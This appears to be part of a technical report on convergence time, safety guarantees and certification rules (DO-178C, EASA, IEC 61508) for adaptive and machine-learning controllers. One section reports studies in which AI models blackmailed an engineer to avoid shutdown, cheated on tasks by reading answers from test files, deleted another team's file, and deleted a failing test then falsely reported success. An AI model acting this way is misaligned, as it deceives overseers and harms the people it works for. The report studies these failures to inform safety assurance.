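This curve has two valleys. The error is about 0.005 at the bottom of one (w ≈ −1.04) and 0.60 at the bottom of the other (w ≈ 0.96). If the starting weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, small steps lead to the worse valley 48% of the time. The slope is zero at the bottom of both valleys, so a stopping rule based on the slope is met in either one, and every run can finish on time.

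A low error can also mislead if engineers measure it on the learner's training data. Van Wesel and Goodloe describe overfitting, in which a learner memorizes its training data but does badly on new data, and note that sensor noise makes it worse. Suppose Jacklin's artificial neuron, which has six weights, can represent the true relationship exactly. If engineers fit it by least squares to n measurements whose noise has variance σ², the average squared error is σ²(1 − 6/n) on those measurements but σ²(1 + 6/n) on new ones at the same inputs. With 60 measurements, the two errors are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ². With six, they are zero and 2σ². The error on the training data is therefore lowest when the learner has the least data, which is likely to be just after damage, when it also has little time to converge.

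Sometimes the convergence criterion leaves out safety requirements. In van Wesel and Goodloe's gearbox example, convergence and its rate are two of eight safety requirements. The others forbid shifting down in first gear or up in fifth, limit the engine speed to between 1,000 and 6,000 revolutions per minute (with an exception for low revolutions in first gear), and rule out shifting twice in a row or too often. The rewards don't cover shifting twice in a row, so if a double shift gets the car up to speed sooner, a gearbox that has converged perfectly will shift twice.

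Adding a penalty may not make the system safe, because a converged learner still takes a risk whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of incurring it. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest 10⁻⁵ as a possible limit on the probability of over-revving the engine. To enforce that limit through rewards alone, the penalty must be at least 100,000 times the largest gain available from taking the risk.

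A system may also leave a good solution after reaching it, and T would not show this because it records only the first time the system meets the criterion. Nguyen describes parameter drift, in which a small disturbance makes an adaptive parameter grow without limit while the control signals stay bounded. Designers can damp the parameters or set limits on them in advance, but the aircraft then follows commands less closely.

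Efforts to reduce P(late) can make such problems worse. According to Nguyen, a large learning gain reduces the delay that the control loop can tolerate. In the simplest such loop, the error shrinks at a rate of k times its value τ seconds earlier, and the loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2. Raising k from 10 to 30 per second makes the error shrink three times as fast when there is no delay, but cuts the tolerable delay from 157 to 52 milliseconds, about the same as the signal delay on the F-15.

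### Passing the test and failing elsewhere

Experiments on language models have measured how far success in training carries over to other situations. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The average rate of bad behaviour on three test dilemmas fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers included more ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

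Training would therefore have met a convergence criterion of, say, 2%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

Kutasov and colleagues matched the test result of an 85-million-token dataset with a very different one of 3 million tokens, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on the smaller dataset did better in the audits. So two training runs can meet the same criterion and behave differently elsewhere. The researchers also warn that training on cases like the test makes remaining problems harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals them.

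AI agents can also meet a criterion by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This run would pass a criterion based on free space.

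Cheating can greatly inflate a measured success rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. They passed the rest by methods such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. An engineer who timed the passes without checking how the models achieved them would overstate the success rate by almost 60%. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

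A system's own report that it has finished properly still needs to be checked. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

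A flight controller won't search the internet for answers, so these percentages are of little use for estimating P(wrong) in aviation. But the gearbox example has the same underlying problem. Training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that the designers didn't want and forgot to penalise.

### Outside the assumed conditions

Van Wesel and Goodloe divide a learning system's assumptions into four layers: the environment, the platform (such as its sensors), the data and the algorithm. Assumptions in one layer can depend on those in the layers below, so one violation can cause others. Suppose the gearbox's sensors are accurate to within 5% only in a certain temperature range. On a colder day, the readings are worse, the gearbox learns from bad data, and the conditions of its convergence theorem may no longer hold. A bad reading can affect every later decision because the learner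 changes itself in response.

The Claude models went through a similar change of conditions. Kutasov and colleagues report that the safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats. That had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 to act on its own with software tools. Adding tool definitions to the training chats substantially reduced bad behaviour in the test dilemmas, even though the tools didn't help with the requests.

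Damage can also slow learning when an aircraft most needs to adapt quickly. The error in an average of n noisy readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if damage doubles the sensor noise, the learner needs four times as many readings to be equally accurate. A controller that normally takes 1.5 seconds would take 6. Damage may also shorten the deadline. If a mildly damaged aircraft stays recoverable for 10 seconds but a severely damaged one for only 3, a test that always uses the 10-second deadline will pass the 6-second controller even in the severe case, where it is too slow.

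P(outside) is hard to estimate because a simulator produces only the conditions that engineers thought to include. The evidence has to come from real events. If 59 independent, representative cases of damage in service all fell within the assumed range, they would support a P(outside) of at most 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a bound of 0.0001 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 cases, which is more than airlines can supply.

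Attackers are a different problem because they don't choose inputs at random. Van Wesel and Goodloe mention nearly invisible changes to an image that drastically alter how a neural network classifies it. If one input in a billion causes a dangerous error, random testing will hardly ever find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Attackers can also succeed by trying repeatedly. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people tried to get past the safeguards of 24 AI models, and 0.3% of attempts succeeded against even the most resistant model. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed.

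### Harm before the deadline

The three-part bound leaves out harm done during learning. A system can cause such harm and still converge on time to a safe solution, so engineers need to add a fourth probability for it.

A reinforcement learner can act unsafely before it converges, because it has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Suppose the gearbox makes ten decisions a second and picks one of its three actions (shift up, shift down or stay) at random 1% of the time. In first gear, a third of these random actions are forbidden downshifts, so the gearbox will attempt two of them a minute on average, however soon it later converges.

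If harm occurs at a rate of at most h per second during learning, the probability of any harm is at most h multiplied by the mean convergence time. For h = 0.001 and a mean of 3 seconds, the bound is 0.003, which is 30 times P(late) in the earlier example. Faster learning helps by lowering the mean. Halving the mean halves the bound, even if the slowest runs take as long as before.

### Putting safety into the criterion

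Engineers can guard against wrong solutions by making the convergence criterion stricter. They could require a low error on fresh data, commands that stay within safe limits, and a result that holds for a full second. In the example with two valleys, requiring an error below 0.1 would rule out the worse valley.

On its own, a stricter criterion mostly turns wrong solutions into late ones. Suppose it rejects 90% of the wrong solutions, and the learner can't correct them in time. P(wrong) falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but P(late) rises from 0.0001 to 0.0091, so their sum is unchanged. The benefit is that these failures are now visible, so engineers can count them in tests, and the system can hand over to a fallback controller or restart. With two valleys, ten random starts all lead to the worse one only about 0.07% of the time.

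The convergence criterion can include only what the system can measure before the deadline. It can check that an aircraft's error has been small for a second, but not that the aircraft will respond well to a manoeuvre the pilot hasn't tried yet. A stricter criterion also takes longer to meet, which may push some good runs past the deadline.

### Reaching the target while avoiding danger

A proof can cover the deadline and safety together. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) studies the probability that a system reaches its target within a fixed number of steps and stays in a safe set until it does.

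For a Markov chain, the backward recursion gives the probability of finishing safely by the deadline with only one change, setting R(k, s) to 0 for every unsafe state s. Suppose that each attempt in the four-stage procedure succeeds with probability 0.5, fails harmlessly with probability 0.49 and causes an accident with probability 0.01. Within 16 attempts, 91.6% of runs finish safely, 7.6% end in an accident and 0.8% are still going. If the accidents were harmless failures instead, 1.1% would still be going, so counting only unfinished runs makes the dangerous version look slightly better. With no deadline, the share that finishes safely would rise only to 92.4%.

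Systems with continuous states need a different method. The reach-avoid supermartingale that Chatterjee and colleagues describe limits the probability of entering an unsafe state to 1 − p, and the budget argument adds 1/(ηN) for runs that are still going after N steps. A theorem in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) leads to a term that shrinks much faster as N grows. A special case of the theorem requires a nonnegative function W that is at least 1 at every state that is neither unsafe nor in the target. From each of these states, the expected value of W after one step must be at most α times its current value, where α is less than 1.

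After N steps, the runs that have reached neither the target nor an unsafe state contribute at most W(x₀)αᴺ to the average of W. Each of them has a W of at least 1, so their probability can't exceed W(x₀)αᴺ. Adding the runs that may enter an unsafe state gives

P(not safely in the target by step N) ≤ (1 − p) + W(x₀)αᴺ.

With p = 0.99, W(x₀) = 50 and α = 0.95, the bound is about 1.2% after 200 steps, and most of that comes from the unsafe states.

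Such a proof covers wrong solutions and harm on the way to the target, but only for the dangers engineers have listed as unsafe states. It doesn't reduce P(outside), because it still depends on the model of the motion and the noise.

### Limiting exploration and monitoring assumptions

A learner can explore more safely if another component checks each action before it takes effect. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose intercepting the gearbox's choices and making it choose again whenever an action is illegal. This would stop every forbidden downshift in first gear, because the rule depends only on the current gear. Preventing the engine from over-revving is harder, because the checker has to predict the result of each shift. It can learn a model of this during training, but the predictions are reliable only if training resembled real use.

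Chatterjee and colleagues describe two related approaches. In shielding, a backup controller takes over whenever the main one might break a safety rule. Constrained reinforcement learning limits the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, which is a weaker guarantee because it applies only on average. A limit of 0.01 dangerous events per episode allows one event in one episode out of every hundred, or ten events in one episode out of every thousand.

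All these restrictions can slow learning, because the learner gets no data about actions it isn't allowed to try. A designer who reduces harm during learning may therefore have to accept a higher P(late).

Monitoring the assumptions is the most direct way to reduce the risk from P(outside). Suppose a monitor detects 80% of the episodes outside the assumed conditions early enough to hand control to a fallback, and the fallback fails in 2% of the episodes it receives. The risk from outside conditions then falls from 0.05 to 0.0108. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, the resulting fallback failures add about 0.0002. The total risk falls from 0.0601 to about 0.021, whereas eliminating late convergence would have reduced it only to 0.06.

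An 80% detection rate may be optimistic. Van Wesel and Goodloe expect environmental assumptions to be the easiest to check, since an accelerometer can detect whether the road is too steep for the gearbox. Faulty sensors are harder to detect, and it may not be possible to check the statistical properties of the data while the system is running. Nguyen also lists what to monitor, and what to infer from it, as unsolved problems.

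### When convergence is most of the safety case

Convergence on time matters most when a computer can check the answer before anything acts on it. For example, when an optimiser solves a convex problem inside a controller, any local minimum is also a global minimum, the controller can check the error and the input limits directly, and the calculation does no harm before it ends. Engineers must still show that the equations in the problem describe the machine well enough.

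A path planner for a stationary robot is similar. Checking a finished path for collisions is much easier than finding a path, so P(wrong) can be very small if the map is accurate. If the robot is already moving or the obstacles can move, the safety argument depends more on the accuracy of the map and the robot's motion during planning.

When a frozen network brings a vehicle to rest, engineers also have to show that the vehicle avoids unsafe states on the way. A proof that it does both can cover most of the safety case if the system is small and its operating conditions are well known.

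A flight controller that relearns after damage must converge, but convergence is a small part of its safety case. The aircraft keeps flying while the controller learns, and the damage may be a kind that nobody tested. On the F-15, the roll network met its own criterion while the aircraft was oscillating.

Convergence time is an even smaller part of showing that a software agent with broad access to other people's files is safe. Finishing late is often harmless, and the main difficulty is specifying which ways of finishing are acceptable.

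## What certification rules and standards accept

A convergence guarantee is of little use to an aircraft maker unless a regulator accepts it as evidence. Aviation rules are based on the assumption that software behaves in service as it did in testing. Draft rules and standards for machine learning mostly keep that assumption, because they require engineers to freeze the system before use. Regulators are therefore more likely to accept a probabilistic claim about convergence for a frozen controller than for one that relearns in flight.

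### How DO-178C works

Most developers of airborne software seek approval through DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011 as the successor to DO-178B. They first assess how serious a failure of the software would be, which sets its level from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how many objectives they must meet: 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

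Developers write requirements, refine them into code and record which requirement each piece of code implements. They derive tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

All of this works only if someone can write down a test's correct output in advance. But a learner's output depends on its parameters, which depend on everything it has encountered so far. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* traces the difficulty to DO-178's requirements-based tests, which assume software that doesn't adapt. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, points out that adaptive systems deliberately leave some behaviour to be learned in flight, whereas DO-178B calls for a complete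 specification and a demonstration that the software does everything specified and nothing else.

Code coverage is also nearly meaningless for a system that is still learning. The F-15's networks applied one update rule to 23 weights 80 times a second, so a test could run every line of that rule almost immediately. But the weights would have 10²³ possible combinations even if each could take only ten values. Frozen networks have a similar problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

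DO-178C covers timing by requiring developers to examine the worst-case execution time of their code. This bounds how long one update takes but not how many updates the learner needs, so developers have to write their own requirement for a convergence deadline.

Probabilistic evidence is harder to use for certification. Regulators set numerical targets for aircraft systems, roughly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. But meeting the objectives for a software level doesn't establish a failure rate for the software, and DO-178C offers no guidance on software reliability models, on the grounds that their results don't warrant enough confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller converges on time in 99.9% of episodes therefore doesn't satisfy any objective by itself. An applicant can propose it as an alternative method, which the regulator would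 judge case by case.

### Jacklin's certification gaps

In 2008, Jacklin sorted the guidance in DO-178B into 25 items and judged six of them harder to satisfy for adaptive software. The six were the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the records of development, and the developer's plan for how the software will meet the rules.

Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin replied that a company can produce the documents, but that DO-178B has no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and an engineering representative make that judgment, and they had no certified adaptive controller to compare a new one with.

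The gap in requirements exists partly because certifiers lack suitable measures. Engineers describe a conventional controller by its gain margin and phase margin, which indicate how far its loop is from instability. These margins lose their meaning when the controller keeps changing its own gains. A convergence criterion with a deadline would at least give certifiers something to measure, but they would still need a separate measure of how close the learning is to failing.

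DO-178B also calls for tests to be defined, with pass and fail criteria, before anyone writes code. In practice, Jacklin says, engineers try out fixes in simulation until something works, and rarely record what failed. Without those records, a statistician can't tell how many settings the team tried on the same test problems, and so can't tell how strict the test has to be.

Covering all the flight conditions is also difficult. Jacklin describes a method that picks a few values for each parameter and simulates every combination. With five values for each of three parameters, this takes 125 runs (the paper prints 243, which is 3⁵ instead of 5³). With 12 parameters, it takes 244 million runs, or almost eight years at one run a second. Drawing conditions at random avoids this growth because the number of runs then depends only on ε and δ. But a random sample may contain none of the extreme combinations,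 and Jacklin objects to probabilistic analysis for this reason, arguing that safety of flight requires stability "at the corner cases too".

I think this objection is the main obstacle to a purely statistical convergence argument.

A certifier who wants every extreme case covered has to ask for a proof or a set of targeted tests, which sampled runs can supplement but not replace.

For redundancy, DO-178B recommends two different implementations of the same function, so that comparing them can reveal a fault. But Jacklin notes that two adaptive controllers may reach the same end state by different routes. A disagreement while they are still learning could therefore mean that one is faulty or only that they are learning differently.

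Jacklin suggests either narrowing what the controller has to do or monitoring it in flight. A controller that the pilot activates might also fall into a less demanding category. One autopilot for light aircraft, which has a button that levels the wings from up to 75 degrees of roll, was certified as a tool for the pilot rather than as an automatic adaptive controller.

### A maximum convergence time without a number

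NASA and the FAA both sponsored later studies of the problem. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) surveys adaptive and intelligent algorithms and identifies certification gaps for each. It attributes the general barrier to the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, conclude that software assurance alone can't make an adaptive system safe. Engineers must first set safety objectives for the whole system and turn them into requirements that the software developers can verify. The study proposes five objectives, with an adaptive flight controller in mind:

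| Objective | Some of the suggested means |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is stable and converges | Proofs, stated assumptions, a maximum convergence time |
| It remains stable and converges in operation | Monitors, limits on inputs and learned parameters |
| It controls the aircraft only when appropriate | Rules for engaging and disengaging it |
| Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt | A gradual handover, learning before it takes control |
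| It doesn't adapt to noise or drift from a good solution | A dead zone, updates only when the data are informative |

Wilkinson and colleagues list the maximum convergence time as one example of a constraint that engineers should define, but they don't give a number for it or a probability with which the system must meet it. Their example of a convergence proof is a Lyapunov proof, which can show that a system converges without showing how long it takes. An applicant could therefore supply such a proof and still have no evidence that the system meets the deadline.

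The objectives can also conflict. A dead zone keeps a controller from learning noise, but on the F-15 it also kept the roll network from learning while the aircraft oscillated. Engineers would have to show that one dead-zone setting satisfies both the first and fifth objectives.

Wilkinson and colleagues want certifiers to rely more on analysis, simulation and formal proof, because a learning system has too many possible states to test. A ranking supermartingale that a verifier has checked is a formal proof about a model, so it would suit their approach better than several thousand runs without a failure. They also hold that a requirement is valid only if there is a way to verify it, so a deadline that nobody knows how to check would not be a valid requirement.

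The study identifies two missing techniques: a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes whose members engineers could treat alike, and a way to measure how much of the learned state space the verification has covered. Even so, it concludes that existing regulations need no major change. That seems optimistic, given that the study examined a single example controller, left its analysis of the DO-178C objectives unfinished and called for a demonstration on a real system. The study was also research for the FAA and does not set FAA policy.

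### Freezing the system before use

Industry has since chosen to start with the easier case of systems that learn during development but not in service. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) reports on a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. They concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to such systems. They also found a large literature on machine learning but little research on assuring its safety.

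For such a system, engineers gather most of the convergence evidence during development, when a missed deadline only causes a delay. In the earlier example with two valleys, 48% of training runs settled in the worse one. That would be a disaster in flight, but during development engineers can discard those runs and train again. Certifiers then need evidence about the network the engineers kept, and its training time hardly matters.

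European guidance gives developers another reason not to rely on a proof that training converges, because it could create more work than it saves. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's concept papers, developers who claim their training process reliably produces a safe model should also qualify the training environment, including its hardware and software libraries. The preferred approach is to rely on that environment as little as possible and verify the frozen model.

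A frozen network must still meet a deadline in operation if it guides a search or steers a machine to a target. Engineers can then test exactly the software that will fly, and the methods for calculating or sampling T are simpler to apply because the network no longer learns.

The European guidance can accommodate a probabilistic claim, since one of its objectives calls for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises to new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants would typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis to meet it. If engineers count a missed deadline as an error, the bound on P(T > D) from sampled runs is such a bound, but it would hold only for the computer they tested. Takano's scan matcher, for example, ran far more slowly on a Raspberry Pi than on a laptop. EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis whenever the platform changes.

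A frozen network can also adapt if it has a memory. For example, a network that receives the last two seconds of commands and responses as input could detect that an aileron has stopped working and change its commands without changing any weights. Engineers can test it as fixed software, because the same recorded history always produces the same output. But it still needs time to detect the damage, so it has a convergence time in flight. This may be the most practical way to get some of the benefit of relearning under rules that exclude online learning.

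### Failure targets outside aviation

Standards for industrial safety look more welcoming to a probabilistic argument. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) with numerical targets:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
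|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The miss probability, ε, is a probability of failure per demand, like the SIL figures for rare demands. When a system must relearn after a fault, each fault is a demand, and the system fails it by converging too late. If late convergence were its only dangerous failure, an ε of 0.0005 would fall within SIL 3.

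In practice, engineers calculate these figures mainly from random hardware failures. For software, the standard grades development techniques by level, much as DO-178C grades its objectives. Its tables advise against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and against software that reconfigures itself in operation. A developer can depart from this advice but has to justify doing so.

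Some engineers argue that software shouldn't be given a failure probability, because it doesn't wear out and a program either contains a fault or doesn't. Littlewood and other statisticians reply that the inputs that trigger a fault arrive unpredictably, so failures occur at some rate even if the program is deterministic. An annex to IEC 61508 covers statistical evidence for existing software. It lists the number of failure-free demands needed at 95% confidence, from about 30 for SIL 1 to about 30,000 for SIL 4.

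For convergence times, the statisticians have the stronger case, because T varies between episodes even when the code has no fault. The practical objection is more serious, because the annex assumes that testers notice every failure and that test demands resemble those in service. Nobody can be sure that simulated damage resembles real damage.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to class I. Those standards fall short for class II, but developers can identify suitable additional methods. No adequate set of methods is known for class III. A convex optimiser with a certified iteration count would probably belong in class I, and many frozen networks in class II. A controller that relearns after unknown damage looks like class III, unless someone can bound what it learns and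 how long it takes.

A technical report only gives guidance, whereas the planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. TS 22440 alone is unlikely to settle what ε is acceptable, because a convergence argument would still need a numerical target from the application's safety standard.

ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, calls for a safety argument from manufacturers, supported by evidence that could include measured convergence times. ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers the verification and validation of AI systems, including by formal methods and simulation. Both leave room for probabilistic evidence, but a manufacturer would have to justify its chosen deadline and the probability of missing it.

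### Where regulators stand in late 2026

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers, and none at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. Placing a network inside a larger system doesn't lower its assurance level.

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a later proposal that extends the scope to unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being given correct answers. The proposal applies to AI that assists people or works with them, but not to more autonomous systems. It is EASA's response to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects the resulting rules to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026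 that would apply this framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Guidance that covers reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow a controller that learns in flight, because engineers can train a reinforcement learner in a simulator and then freeze it.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap likewise puts "learned" systems first and leaves "learning" ones for later. The FAA works from individual applications. In one project, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function was at level D, the lowest with any objectives, and pilots could ignore the advice. Collins and the FAA used an issue paper, a document for resolving new certification questions, to agree on what evidence would be enough.

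A probabilistic convergence argument may fit the FAA's approach better than EASA's. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model performs. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for several measurable characteristics, including the expected error and the level of confidence. Evidence that a frozen controller reaches its target on time concerns the finished system and includes an error rate and a confidence level. The FAA hasn't said it would accept such evidence, so an applicant would have to negotiate its use through an issue paper.

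SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing the industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised offline learning, up to level C. They plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. The presentation describes machine-learning safety in terms of performance at thresholds and acceptable error, so the standard might accept a stated miss probability.

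Work on the standard has been slow. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

The systems that regulators are prepared to consider first, those limited to level C, are also the ones for which repeated runs can provide enough evidence of convergence. Suppose a frozen planner has to find a path once in every 100 flight hours, and a late answer would be a major failure. An ε of 0.001 keeps late answers to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and about 3,000 runs without a late answer can support that ε at 95% confidence. If a late answer were catastrophic, ε would have to be 10⁻⁷, and the test would need about 30 million runs.
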